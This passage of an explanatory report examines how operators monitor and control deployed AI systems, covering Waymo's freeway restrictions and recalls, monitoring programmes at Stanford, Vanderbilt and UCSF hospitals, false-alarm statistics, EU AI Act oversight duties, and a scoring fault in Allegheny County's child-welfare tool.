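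California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses driverless cars in the state, barred Waymo from its freeways on 11 November. The department called the driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the entries had recurred after the corrective actions that followed the May incidents. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the restriction lasts until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* notes that this was the second such halt in California in 2026.

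California's decision isn't premature just because the freeway events, according to Waymo, caused no collisions or injuries. People work on foot in these closures, and a regulator that waited for a statistically clear rise in deaths would have to wait for several deaths. Eleven entries in six weeks, after a fix meant to prevent them, give good reason to doubt the fix much earlier than that.

On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned intersections where police direct traffic by hand. The second followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Waymo had finished the hand-signal update on 6 November but was still working on the freeway update, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).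 At the end of November, the only remedy for the freeway problem was still to keep the cars off freeways.

### How quickly each lever works, and how far it reaches

| Control lever | Time taken | Reach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote assistance | Usually seconds or minutes | One car | The agent may be wrong, as in Austin |
| Excluding roads or hours | One day, after the May freeway entries | All cars in the chosen places or at the chosen times | Passengers lose some routes or hours |
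| Fleet-wide update | 18 days from decision to last car for school buses | Every car | The fix may be incomplete |
| Pausing a service | About a week after the entries on 9 November | All freeway rides in five areas | Passengers lose the service everywhere, even where it worked |
| Regulator's order | Two days after the same entries | California only | It stops the behaviour without correcting its cause |

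Remote assistance also works only if the car detects that it needs help. A car that has misclassified a closed lane as open may never send a request.

When a fault occurs in a known situation, the best first response is usually to exclude the roads or hours involved, because this works before engineers understand the cause. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) reports that Waymo had also done this for flooded roads, limiting service based on weather and changing its maps across the fleet by 20 April 2026.

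According to The Robot Report, the Austin school district asked for a similar restriction, wanting Waymo to stop operating while school buses loaded and unloaded children. If loading and unloading take four hours a day on 180 school days, the restriction would cover 720 hours, or about 8% of the year. Those are busy hours, so Waymo would lose more than 8% of its rides, but its cars would meet hardly any stopped school buses. The January incident happened at 7:55 a.m. while students were boarding, so Waymo was evidently still operating at those times. Accepting the request until the fix was shown to work would have been safer.

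Waymo fixed the school-bus fault with new software. Rolling back to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT, might have been faster, but it would also have removed the other changes made since August.

The hardest decision is when to lift a restriction. Suppose cars had been entering 1 in 200 of the freeway closures they encountered. Even if an update improved nothing, they would have a 37% chance of getting through the next 200 encounters without entering a closure. By the same formula as before, Waymo would need about 600 such encounters without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen.

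Waymo could collect some of this evidence in simulation or on closed tracks, where it can arrange cones in many ways. Real closures are a better test, but sending empty cars towards them would put construction workers at risk. California's order applies to Waymo's permits for driverless service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). If testing with a safety driver remains possible, Waymo could send cars past real closures and count each time the driver takes over as a failure.

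## Many AI tools at once: Stanford, Vanderbilt and UCSF hospitals

Waymo's engineers monitor one driving system, but a large hospital may use dozens of AI tools, some supplied by vendors and some built by its own staff, and the same few people may have to monitor them all. Three US health systems have set up programmes for this. Stanford Health Care links each measure to an action, Vanderbilt University Medical Center has built a dashboard for many models, and the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) has developed a procedure for choosing what to measure. The operators are the hospitals' leaders and technical teams, and the front-line users are doctors, nurses and case managers.

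### Stanford's monitoring plans

*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) divides monitoring at Stanford into three parts. System integrity covers whether a tool runs without errors and whether changes to the hospital's other software have disrupted it. Performance covers whether its outputs stay accurate as medical practice changes. Impact covers whether it still benefits clinicians and patients. Each tool's monitoring plan specifies what to measure, when to review it, who must act if it changes, and what they should do. Leaders use the results to decide which tools to update, modify or retire.

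One of Stanford's tools looks for undiagnosed peripheral artery disease, which reduces blood flow to the limbs. Tsering (2025), in *Stanford develops AI tool to identify peripheral artery disease*, describes how it works. A model picks out primary care patients who are likely to have the disease, and the hospital asks them about symptoms. If they have any, it notifies their doctor, who can refer them to a vascular clinic for a test that compares blood flow in the limbs with that in the arm. Stanford's plan for this tool covers all three parts. An invented version shows how such a plan could work:

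| Part | Measure | Review | Who acts | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System integrity | Share of patients with no laboratory results | Daily | Data engineer | Repair the data feed |
| Performance | Share of tested patients who have the disease | Quarterly | Data scientist | Recalibrate the model or move the threshold |
| Impact | Share of patients with symptoms who complete the test | Monthly | Head of primary care | Fix the booking process, or retire the tool |

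Naming a different person for each measure saves time, because a data scientist can do little about some problems. If patients stop completing the test, for example, the cause may be a shortage of appointments, as it could have been at the falls clinic. *Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception*, a viewpoint on a digital health platform, recommends writing the plan before launch and including criteria for rolling back or retiring the tool. These criteria are easier to agree on before anyone depends on the tool.

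### What Stanford's tools have shown in use

*Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports results from ChatEHR, Stanford's system for using large language models with patients' full medical records. ChatEHR runs seven automations, each applying fixed instructions to a set group of patients. Clinicians can also ask it questions in a chat window.

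For each automation, clinicians prepare a set of test cases with correct answers, and engineers rerun the test whenever the language model changes. They also periodically extract some of the same patients' records again. If the new copy lacks notes that the old one contained, the fault is in the data retrieval, and replacing the model would not help.

| Automation | Performance | What happened next |
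|---|---|---|
| Finds patients who may suit hospice care | 81% of clinicians' feedback was positive | 20% of the patients whom clinicians confirmed got a referral to inpatient hospice care |
| Finds surgical patients who may need joint medical care | 77.9% of feedback was positive | The service saw 50% of confirmed patients |
| Looks for infections after surgery | Target: reviewers confirm 10% of flagged cases | No figure |
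| Finds patients who could move to a unit for less serious cases | No figure, because it began before Stanford consistently collected feedback | About 1,700 transfers a year |

A hospital can't apply one accuracy threshold to all these tools. Stanford accepts nine false alarms for each real infection because the infection tool is a first screen that should miss as few cases as possible. But the hospice tool would be nearly useless if clinicians agreed with only 10% of its suggestions.

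The feedback also covers only patients a tool flagged, so it can't show how many suitable patients the tool missed. Stanford treats the actions in the last column as measures of impact, but some of those patients would have received the same care without the tool.

The financial estimates are weaker still. Shah and colleagues assume that each question in the chat window saves ten minutes. If 100 users each ask three questions a day, that saves 50 hours a day, worth about $2.2 million a year at $120 an hour. If a question saved only two minutes, the value would be about $440,000. They acknowledge that staff often can't use the time saved because it comes in small pieces. For example, the transfer automation spares case managers about 120 chart reviews a day, or roughly four hours, but those hours don't directly become additional work.

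### Checking a chat window

The chat window is harder to monitor because clinicians can ask it anything. Stanford opened it to about 7,000 doctors and advanced practice providers in September 2025, and 1,075 had become routine users by the time of the paper. Software sorts their questions by task, but clinicians who checked 100 questions agreed with its sorting only about 70% of the time. The most common medical task was summarising a record.

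A second language model checks the summaries against the patient's record. It counts hallucinations (statements with no support in the record) and inaccuracies (statements that contradict it). In 719 summaries from the first three months, it found an average of 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies per summary. Half the summaries had at least two errors. Staff who reviewed errors from the earlier pilot mostly found events in the wrong order, confused numbers, and actions attributed to the wrong person.

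Users seemed fairly satisfied. Of their ratings of patient history summaries, 72.6% were positive, but only about 5% of users gave any feedback. The ratings and the error counts come from different samples, and many of the errors may be harmless. Still, an operator who saw only the ratings would probably have underestimated the number of errors, just as OpenAI overestimated the quality of its April 2025 update. Shah and colleagues also worry that users will check summaries less as they get used to them. They suggest tracking how often users open the source documents, and plan to link each statement to its place in the record.

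### Vanderbilt's dashboard

Vanderbilt's system is called VAMOS, short for Vanderbilt Algorithmovigilance Monitoring and Operations System. Algorithmovigilance means monitoring algorithms in use. Peter Embi, now a professor at Vanderbilt, coined the word in 2020 by analogy with pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines after approval.

Salwei, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered design of an artificial intelligence monitoring system*, explain how the team designed it. Clinicians, leaders and technical experts took part in nine design sessions, which produced the early prototypes. The team then interviewed eight people about a working version, and specialists checked it for usability problems. The resulting system has three levels of detail:

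- a performance dashboard
- "accordion" summaries, which expand to show more about a model
- a separate page for each model

These levels suit people with different jobs. A hospital executive may only need to know that one model out of 20 is outside its limits. The data scientist who has to explain why needs that model's full history. Salwei and colleagues found it hard to support people in different parts of the organisation who have to respond to the same problem.

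Healthcare Innovation's *VAMOS Collaborative* describes the dashboard in use with Cornelius, Vanderbilt's model for predicting hospital readmissions. Teams can set limits for accuracy, drift, fairness and how staff respond to alerts. If a measure goes outside its limits, they can investigate, correct the model or pause it. Embi called the system "a 1.0 version". Vanderbilt does not appear to have published evidence that VAMOS has caught a fault sooner or improved patient care.

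Vanderbilt has also made the software open source and formed a collaborative with other health systems, including UCSF and Mass General Brigham. Embi hopes that hospitals using the same algorithm will eventually compare results, though this network is still only a plan. A hospital with many Hispanic patients, for instance, might notice a problem before one with few. Ten hospitals that each had 40 patients from a small group could also pool their data to detect a 10-point gap in errors, like the one in the Amsterdam example, that none could reliably detect alone. They would need to use the same version of the model and the same definition of an error.

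### How UCSF chooses what to measure

UCSF's programme is called IMPACC, the Impact Monitoring Platform for AI in Clinical Care. It began with AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's notes. UCSF's *IMPACC Monitoring* describes how the team chose measures for monitoring the scribes. Researchers collected possible measures from earlier studies, and a panel of clinicians, data scientists and other specialists rated each from 1 to 9 for importance and feasibility. Measures that scored at least 7 for importance and 5 for feasibility went forward. Smaller groups then worked out which cases to sample, where to get the data and how to analyse it, and the full group reviewed the result.

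The procedure prevents a hospital from filling its dashboard with whatever is easiest to count. But the feasibility rule can also remove the most important measures, as these invented ratings show:

| Possible measure | Importance | Feasibility | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time doctors spend on notes | 7 | 9 | Kept |
| Errors in a monthly sample of notes | 9 | 5 | Kept |
| Patients harmed by an error in a note | 9 | 2 | Dropped |
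| Clicks per note | 4 | 9 | Dropped |

A hospital could keep a list of the important measures it dropped and reconsider them each year. Otherwise, people may forget that the dashboard has no information about harm.

UCSF has published this procedure but apparently no results from monitoring the scribes. UCSF's *IMPACC Mission, Values & Commitment* presents the automated monitoring platform as a goal. Of the three programmes, only Stanford's has published detailed figures from everyday use.

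### Monitoring without confirmed answers

Hospitals that use AI to read chest X-rays seldom have a confirmed diagnosis to compare with each result, whereas clinicians at Stanford can quickly say whether a hospice suggestion makes sense. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues tested a system for this situation at two National Health Service trusts in the UK in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026). FAMOS processes images inside each hospital and shares only summary figures. The researchers simulated live use by running 1,462 old X-rays through two commercial AI products, so the study did not affect patients' care.

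FAMOS monitors the images, the AI's results and how often human readers accept those results. For the images, it looks for unusual X-rays. It flagged 78 of 898 at the first site, and most of those 78 had real problems such as poor positioning. The method can therefore find bad images, but the number flagged doesn't measure how common they are. The researchers set the threshold from the most unusual tenth of the images, so FAMOS would have flagged nearly 10% even if every image had been good.

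FAMOS tracks the AI's results with a cumulative-sum chart that adjusts for the patient's age and sex. If 10% of similar patients normally have a positive result for some finding, and the chart is set to detect a doubling of the odds, each positive result adds 0.60 to the running total and each negative result subtracts 0.10. The total tends to fall if the odds haven't changed and to rise if they have doubled.

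The charts signalled a change for three findings with one product and one finding with the other. The researchers set the limits to give each chart about a 5% chance of a false signal, and they didn't correct for the number of charts. At that rate, 80 charts would produce four false signals on average, so some of these signals may be due to chance. The AI could also be inaccurate without causing a signal, if it reported the usual number of abnormalities but in the wrong patients.

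Four readers at each site also accepted or rejected the AI's results for 180 X-rays, in ten sessions over three months. The first site's readers were experienced radiographers with time set aside for the task, and their agreement rate stayed at about 72%. The second site's were radiology registrars (doctors in specialist training), who fitted the task around their clinical work. According to the study's model, their agreement rate rose from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the tenth. No individual reader's chart crossed its limits.

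The increase could be good or bad. In this example, the AI is right about 85 X-rays out of 100:

| | Correct results accepted | Wrong results accepted | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 68 | 2 | 70 |
| Later, if readers learn when to trust the AI | 81 | 2 | 83 |
| Later, if readers stop checking | 68 | 15 | 83 |

The agreement rate is the same in the last two rows, so a hospital would need an expert to re-examine some of the X-rays that readers accepted to tell them apart. Luis and colleagues therefore treat rising agreement as a reason to investigate, not as proof that readers rely too much on the AI.

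The study also lost data because FAMOS kept raw monitoring data for only 30 days, and the researchers tried to extract the second site's data after that. They could therefore report on the images and the AI's results at only one site. Other hospitals could easily lose data the same way. An operator who takes three months to notice a problem needs to keep records for longer than that.

Another approach, described in Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026), is to compare the results of an AI tool for detecting brain bleeds with those of five separate models. If they disagree, the radiologist learns that the result is less certain. The method works with commercial products whose inner workings the hospital can't see, but it won't catch a mistake that all six models make.

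Even when a hospital can check a model's predictions against an outcome, the meaning of that outcome can change. In 2018 Mayo Clinic introduced Control Tower, a model that identifies hospital patients who need palliative care by predicting which patients will have a palliative care consultation. If the palliative care team hired more doctors and saw more patients, the model would seem to miss the kinds of patients it had previously been right to leave out. The people who maintain such a model therefore have to track staffing and referral rules as well as data.

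### False alarms across many measures

A hospital with many tools will get false alarms even if every tool works perfectly. With 50 stable measures and one check a week, it makes 2,600 checks a year. If the results follow a normal distribution, the number of false alarms depends on the limits as follows:

| | Three-sigma limits | Two-sigma limits |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a false alarm at each check | 0.27% | 4.55% |
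| False alarms a year | 7 | 118 |
| Chance of at least one in a given week | 13% | 90% |

The last row assumes that the measures are independent. If a hospital with 30 tools and ten measures for each also checked four patient groups separately, it would have 1,200 charts and about 168 false alarms a year, even with three-sigma limits.

Narrower limits catch more real problems but also raise more false alarms. Suppose ten other measures get worse during the year. Three-sigma limits catch six of them and raise 13 alarms in total, so almost half the alarms are real. Two-sigma limits catch all ten but raise 128 alarms, of which only about one in 13 is real. If each alarm takes three hours to investigate, the narrower limits increase the work from 39 hours to 384.

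People who receive mostly false alarms tend to stop responding, which is called alert fatigue. This may happen to nurses with sepsis warnings and to operators with their own dashboards. If the staff in the example investigated only a third of the 128 alarms, chosen at random, they would find about three of the ten real problems, so they would have done better with the wider limits.

Ranking is one way to use limited time well. Dolin and colleagues suggest methods that control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. The basic version, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, uses p-values. A p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if nothing has changed. The operator ranks the week's 50 p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its rank times 0.10/50, a limit that keeps the share of false alarms at 10% or less on average.

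| Rank | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.008 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.010 |

The operator finds the lowest row where the p-value is within its limit, then investigates that measure and all those above it. If the other 45 p-values also exceed their limits, the operator investigates the top three measures. Three-sigma limits would have flagged only the first measure, and two-sigma limits all five. The basic procedure handles one batch of results, so Dolin and colleagues point to newer versions for continuous monitoring.

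Ranking alarms only by statistical evidence ignores the harm a fault could cause. A moderately unusual result from a tool that looks for infections may deserve attention before a very unusual one from a tool that schedules bed cleaning. A dashboard could therefore sort alarms first by potential harm, then by the strength of the evidence.

Grouping alarms helps when one fault sets off many of them. If a laboratory changes the units of a blood test, 12 charts for five tools might all raise an alarm on the same morning. If the dashboard lists each alarm separately, five teams could end up investigating the same fault. A dashboard that records which tools use which data can show the alarms as one incident and send it to the person who maintains the laboratory feed.

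Escalation means starting with a response that takes little effort and moving to a stronger one if the problem continues. For example, an operator could note a result outside two-sigma limits and investigate only if the next week's result is outside on the same side. With 50 stable measures, this would cause about three false investigations a year, compared with 118 if the operator investigated every result outside the limits. If a measure shifted permanently by two standard deviations, the rule would detect it in six weeks on average, about as quickly as three-sigma limits. But detection always takes at least two weeks, so a measure that could reveal immediate danger also needs a limit that triggers action the same day.

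Hospitals can also check some measures less often. According to Luis and colleagues, Mayo Clinic divides its monitoring of radiology AI into daily, weekly and annual checks. Checking 50 measures monthly at three-sigma limits would produce fewer than two false alarms a year, though a fault could go unnoticed for longer.

### Who may override, suspend and restart a tool

In November 2026 Marcus Schabacker, the head of ECRI, a nonprofit organisation that works on the safety of medical devices, urged hospitals to decide before buying an AI tool who has the authority to intervene. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026) separates this into three decisions: overriding the tool immediately, suspending it across a unit, and bringing it back into use. A hospital might assign them like this, with a further level for suspending the tool everywhere:

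| Decision | Who could make it | What they would need |
|---|---|---|
| Override one output | The clinician treating the patient | Clinical judgement |
| Suspend the tool on one ward | The senior nurse or doctor on duty | A credible report of danger |
| Suspend it everywhere | A member of the technical team on call | A serious fault, or reports from several wards |
| Restart it | The committee that approved it | A known cause and a successful test of the fix |

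Under this scheme, the senior nurse is a front-line user when reading the tool's outputs and an operator when suspending it. Stopping the tool should be easier than restarting it, because a person who suspects danger at night can't wait for a full investigation. If only a committee that met once a month could suspend Stanford's transfer automation, a fault that appeared the day after a meeting could affect about 3,500 chart reviews before the next meeting.

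Suspending a tool also creates work for staff, so the hospital needs to plan for it. Without the transfer automation, case managers would have to spend about four hours a day reviewing charts themselves. Without sepsis alerts, a hospital might add extra checks by nurses. If nobody has prepared an alternative, staff may leave a faulty tool running because they can't manage without it.

Operators can set a specific test for restarting a tool. If they find no sign of the fault in 300 test cases, they can be 95% confident that it affects fewer than 1% of cases, by the same calculation as for Waymo's rare events. A tool that reviews 120 charts a day could reach 300 cases in two and a half days of running silently, as long as somebody checked the results.

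Some health systems share responsibility for each model between a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT specialist, according to the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI). Together they have the knowledge needed to interpret an alarm, but each may assume that another will act, so the hospital should name one person to decide how to respond, with a deputy for nights and holidays. Healthcare Innovation's *Stanford Health Care Focuses on Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models* (2026) reports that senior executives at Stanford sit on the AI committees. Their presence helps with decisions about money and strategy, but a committee is too slow for an emergency.

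Hospitals can test these arrangements with drills and learn from real failures. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes regular reviews of AI errors and near misses, in which staff from several professions reconstruct what happened without blaming anyone. The reviews would include cases where clinicians used consumer AI tools that the hospital had not approved, which wouldn't appear on its dashboard.

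### How common monitoring is, and what the FDA expects

Most hospitals probably monitor their AI tools less than Stanford, Vanderbilt and UCSF do, though the evidence for this is informed judgement rather than counts. According to AMIA's description of a conference panel, *Scaling AI Monitoring in Clinical Care*, few health systems have robust processes for continuous monitoring. IHI writes that most don't have the staff or money to do it comprehensively. In *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, a chief medical informatics officer recalled that "about five years ago, we weren't monitoring anything". The officer's institution then began checking its models once a year.

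The 9% figure in the review that Dolin and colleagues cite refers to surveillance plans for tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), not to monitoring by hospitals. A hospital may monitor a tool whose maker had no such plan, and a maker may never carry out its plan.

US law requires device makers to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, which can also order further studies of some higher-risk devices already on the market. Dolin and colleagues note that the FDA also emphasises monitoring performance in real use in its guidance on medical software. But as of December 2026, the agency does not appear to require continuous performance monitoring for all AI devices. It has asked for advice on how organisations evaluate devices after deployment, and separately on how to regulate devices that use generative AI.

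Proposals differ on how much more the agency should demand. Stanford HAI suggests that policymakers consider requiring vendors to provide monitoring. Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* also says that review before launch is not enough, because some AI devices behave unpredictably only once they are in use. But it warns that badly designed rules could delay useful products, and proposes low-cost surveillance aimed at the devices that need it.

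Schabacker said that the FDA has given ECRI a contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in hospitals over time. ECRI is looking for hospitals to take part, but Schabacker gave no timetable. ECRI has also extended its network for reporting problems with medical devices to cover AI, and has begun receiving reports. The network could connect similar faults at different hospitals, but only after someone at each hospital notices and reports them.

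## The EU duty of human oversight, and whether overseers catch errors

US hospitals largely decide for themselves how closely to monitor an AI tool. The European Union's AI Act will legally require some monitoring, and it relies heavily on people who watch a system and step in when it goes wrong. This assumes that a well-informed person will notice a bad output and act on it. Researchers had a rare chance to test that assumption on real decisions because of a fault in a child-welfare tool in Pennsylvania.

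The duties apply to systems the Act classifies as high-risk. Some are parts of regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Others serve purposes listed in Annex III, such as deciding who receives public benefits or assessing creditworthiness. An organisation can't avoid the duties by having a person approve each output. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk under the European Commission's draft guidelines.

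The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. If a European hospital bought Epic's sepsis model, Epic would be the provider and the hospital the deployer. Each would have some of the controls, so they would share the operator's role.

### What the Act requires

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that overseers can understand its capacities and limits, monitor its operation and detect anomalies, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. myctrl.tools' *Art. 14 Human Oversight* lists the other abilities as interpreting outputs correctly, disregarding them, and interrupting or stopping the system. It gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of global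 turnover.

The European Commission's *Article 26* summarises the deployer's duties, which include following the provider's instructions, assigning competent overseers, monitoring the system and keeping its logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk, it must suspend use. It must also tell the provider or distributor and the national authority without undue delay, according to the text on activeMind.legal. After a serious incident, it must inform the provider immediately, and then the authorities.

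Under Article 72, the provider must collect data on how the system performs in real use and use that data to manage risks, according to agentliability-eu.pages.dev's *EU AI Act · Article 72*. It must do this under a written monitoring plan.

### When the duties begin

As of December 2026, Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products covered by Annex I.

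The Omnibus did not postpone the chapter of the Act that contains Article 72, so on a literal reading the article has applied since 2 August 2026. It probably has little practical effect yet, because the rules that classify a system as high-risk start only on the later dates. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan, which leaves providers of Annex III systems three months to use them.

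The high-risk rules will cover systems already in use only if their design changes significantly after the starting date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. If Amsterdam had kept its Smart Check model running unchanged, and the model counted as high-risk, the city would have had until that date to comply.

This exemption fits poorly with how AI systems go wrong, because input drift, concept drift and changes in use can all alter a system's effects while its design stays the same. A private lender that launched a credit model in November 2027 and never significantly redesigned it could stay outside the rules even if its borrowers changed completely. The exemption could also discourage the lender from making a large improvement, because that would bring the model under the Act.

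The standards that give detailed instructions are also late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and are still developing the rest. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law.

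The Commission published draft guidelines in May 2026 on which systems count as high-risk (European Commission (2026)). It had also planned to issue guidelines that year on the high-risk requirements and the duties of providers and deployers, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. As of December 2026, it does not appear to have published final versions. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has written its own guideline on Article 14.

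Two smaller changes in the Omnibus affect monitoring. Organisations must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure it. Deployers of high-risk systems may now process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, which could help operators compare errors between groups.

### What a dashboard would need to show

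The Act does not prescribe a dashboard, but an operator would need something like one to fulfil these duties.

| Duty | Information needed | What the Act leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits (Art. 14) | Tested accuracy by group and type of case, with a list of untested cases | How well overseers must understand it |
| Detect anomalies (Art. 14) | Inputs, outputs and errors, each beside a baseline | What counts as an anomaly |
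| Stay aware of automation bias (Art. 14) | The share of wrong outputs that staff accept | Whether staff must catch more errors as a result |
| Disregard an output or stop the system (Art. 14) | The records behind each output, and who may stop the system | How much time overseers get for each case |
| Monitor and suspend (Art. 26) | Outcomes, with alert thresholds set in advance | How much evidence should lead to suspension |
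| Keep logs (Art. 26) | The inputs, output, software version and staff decision in each case | Whether six months is enough |
| Monitor after the sale (Art. 72) | Results from all deployers, by version | How much data deployers must send back |

Shen, Tao and colleagues point out in *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (2023) that every method of detecting anomalies needs somebody to specify what behaviour counts as one. An operator who sets wide limits could therefore report no anomalies for years. Shen and colleagues also ask what an organisation should log now so that it can later check for unfairness towards a group that nobody thought of at launch.

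Keeping logs for six months is also not enough when outcomes take longer to appear, as they do for Upstart's loans. A lender that deleted its logs after six months might no longer know which version of the model approved a loan, or what information the model used.

The Act's largest gap is in its approach to automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act concentrates on providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. They also expect the duty to be hard to enforce. An inspector can check whether a hospital warned its nurses about automation bias, but not easily whether a nurse had the warning in mind while using the system. Compliance would be easier to check under a rule about results, such as one requiring deployers to measure how many wrong outputs their staff accept.

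### Overseeing single cases and overseeing the system

The people whom the Act calls overseers can have very different jobs. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, which grew out of a 2025 research seminar, separates three layers of oversight:

- Real-time oversight deals with single outputs. A radiologist corrects an AI-written report before it affects the patient.
- Systemic oversight deals with many outputs together, often over days or weeks. A developer notices that a model has drifted and retrains it.
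- Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts. A compliance officer uses patients' reports to order retraining.

One person can work in more than one layer. The radiologist who corrects a report can also tell the developers that the same mistake keeps appearing, but this helps only if someone receives the message and can act on it.

Most of the abilities listed in Article 14 are useful mainly for single cases, while Articles 26 and 72 depend more on totals across cases. An organisation could give every caseworker an override button and still have nobody reading the totals. In Amsterdam, a caseworker who correctly rejected one wrongful flag could not have seen that the model made more of these mistakes about women.

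According to the framework, overseers can monitor a system successfully only if the relevant information is available, they notice it, and they interpret it correctly. To intervene successfully, they also need the authority and skill to act, and a suitable action must be possible. When the researchers applied their template to a hiring system, they found two formally designated overseers, each of whom might have left a problem for the other to handle.

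Authority is often unclear in hospitals too. Wells and Park (2026), in *AI Comes for Nursing*, write that nurses often have to work with untested AI tools without any guidance on who is responsible for a tool's errors. Their evidence comes partly from focus groups and a survey by a nurses' union, so it shows that some nurses have this complaint but not how common it is.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

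In August 2016, Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, began giving its child-welfare hotline staff a risk score for each call to help them decide whether to investigate a report of abuse or neglect. A technical fault then made some of the scores wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the fault to study whether staff follow bad advice. They note that deliberately giving staff wrong scores for an experiment would have been unethical.

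The tool uses two models. One predicts whether a child will be placed outside the home, and the other whether somebody will report the child again. Each model scores every child in the report from 1 to 20, and staff see the highest score. If any child's placement score is 18 or more, the tool labels the case a "mandatory" investigation. Staff need a supervisor's approval to close such a case.

The fault was that some of the database queries supplying the models with information wrongly returned zero, so a family with a long history could look as if it had none. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores from the full records and found that most were the same as, or very close to, the ones staff had seen. The study covers 11,802 reports up to December 2017 in which staff saw a score and were free to decide.

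| Cases | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| All cases labelled mandatory | 66% |
| Cases wrongly labelled mandatory | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, too low | almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, correct or too high | about 30% |

Staff were good at finding danger the tool had missed. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated those whose risk the tool had underestimated about twice as often as the others. Cases where investigation should have been mandatory were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score staff saw, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low.

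Staff were much worse at resisting false alarms. They closed 43% of the cases wrongly labelled mandatory, compared with 34% of all mandatory cases, so more than half of the wrong labels still led to an investigation. Some of those families may have needed one for reasons outside the score, such as what the caller said. Still, 9 percentage points is a small difference if the question is whether people can recognise a wrong label. De-Arteaga and colleagues view the result more positively, stressing that staff overrode wrong labels more often than mandatory labels overall, even though overriding required approval.

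The staff did take some account of the tool. Before its introduction, they investigated 58% of the cases that it would have made mandatory, and afterwards they investigated 71% of the mandatory cases. The share of all cases they investigated stayed at around 45%, probably because the county investigates as many cases as it has staff for.

Later decisions support the staff's judgement on the underestimated cases. When investigators visited families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they offered services in more than half of the cases where the score was too low, and in 15% of the others. This is better evidence than agreement with the recalculated score, which is also a prediction, but it reflects what a social worker decided and doesn't show whether a child was harmed.

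### Why nobody stopped the fault itself

De-Arteaga and colleagues write that the fault came to light "some time after" the tool's launch. They give no date, but their data cover 17 months. While the fault lasted, front-line users corrected some of its effects case by case, which protected some children but didn't repair the queries. The county has since repaired them, and De-Arteaga and colleagues praise it for disclosing the problem.

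Part of the reason may be that staff saw only the score and couldn't see that the tool had counted a family's earlier reports as zero. If the screen had shown the inputs, somebody might have noticed the mismatch. De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that showing the inputs could also have led staff to trust the summary and stop opening the full records.

An operator could have found the fault by counting the families recorded as having zero earlier reports. Suppose 40% of families have an earlier report on file, and a faulty query misses the reports for a quarter of those families. The dashboard would then show only 30% of families with an earlier report. The county had about 160 eligible reports a week, so the standard error for two weeks of data is √(0.4 × 0.6/320) = 2.7 percentage points. The 10-point shortfall would be outside three-sigma limits.

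But this works only with the right baseline. If the fault existed from the first day, a control chart based on the tool's first months would treat 30% as normal. The county would have needed to compare live data with the 2010 to 2014 records it had used to train the models. It could also have recalculated a sample of recent scores every night. Some differences would not indicate a fault, because a family's record changes as a case develops, such as when staff identify a different adult as the perpetrator.

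### What helps people resist bad advice

The hotline staff had advantages that many overseers lack. They could check a family's history in the county's records, they had time to do so, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues can't say how much each factor mattered, and they wonder whether people hired after the launch would do as well. This is a reason for operators to have new staff practise without the tool first.

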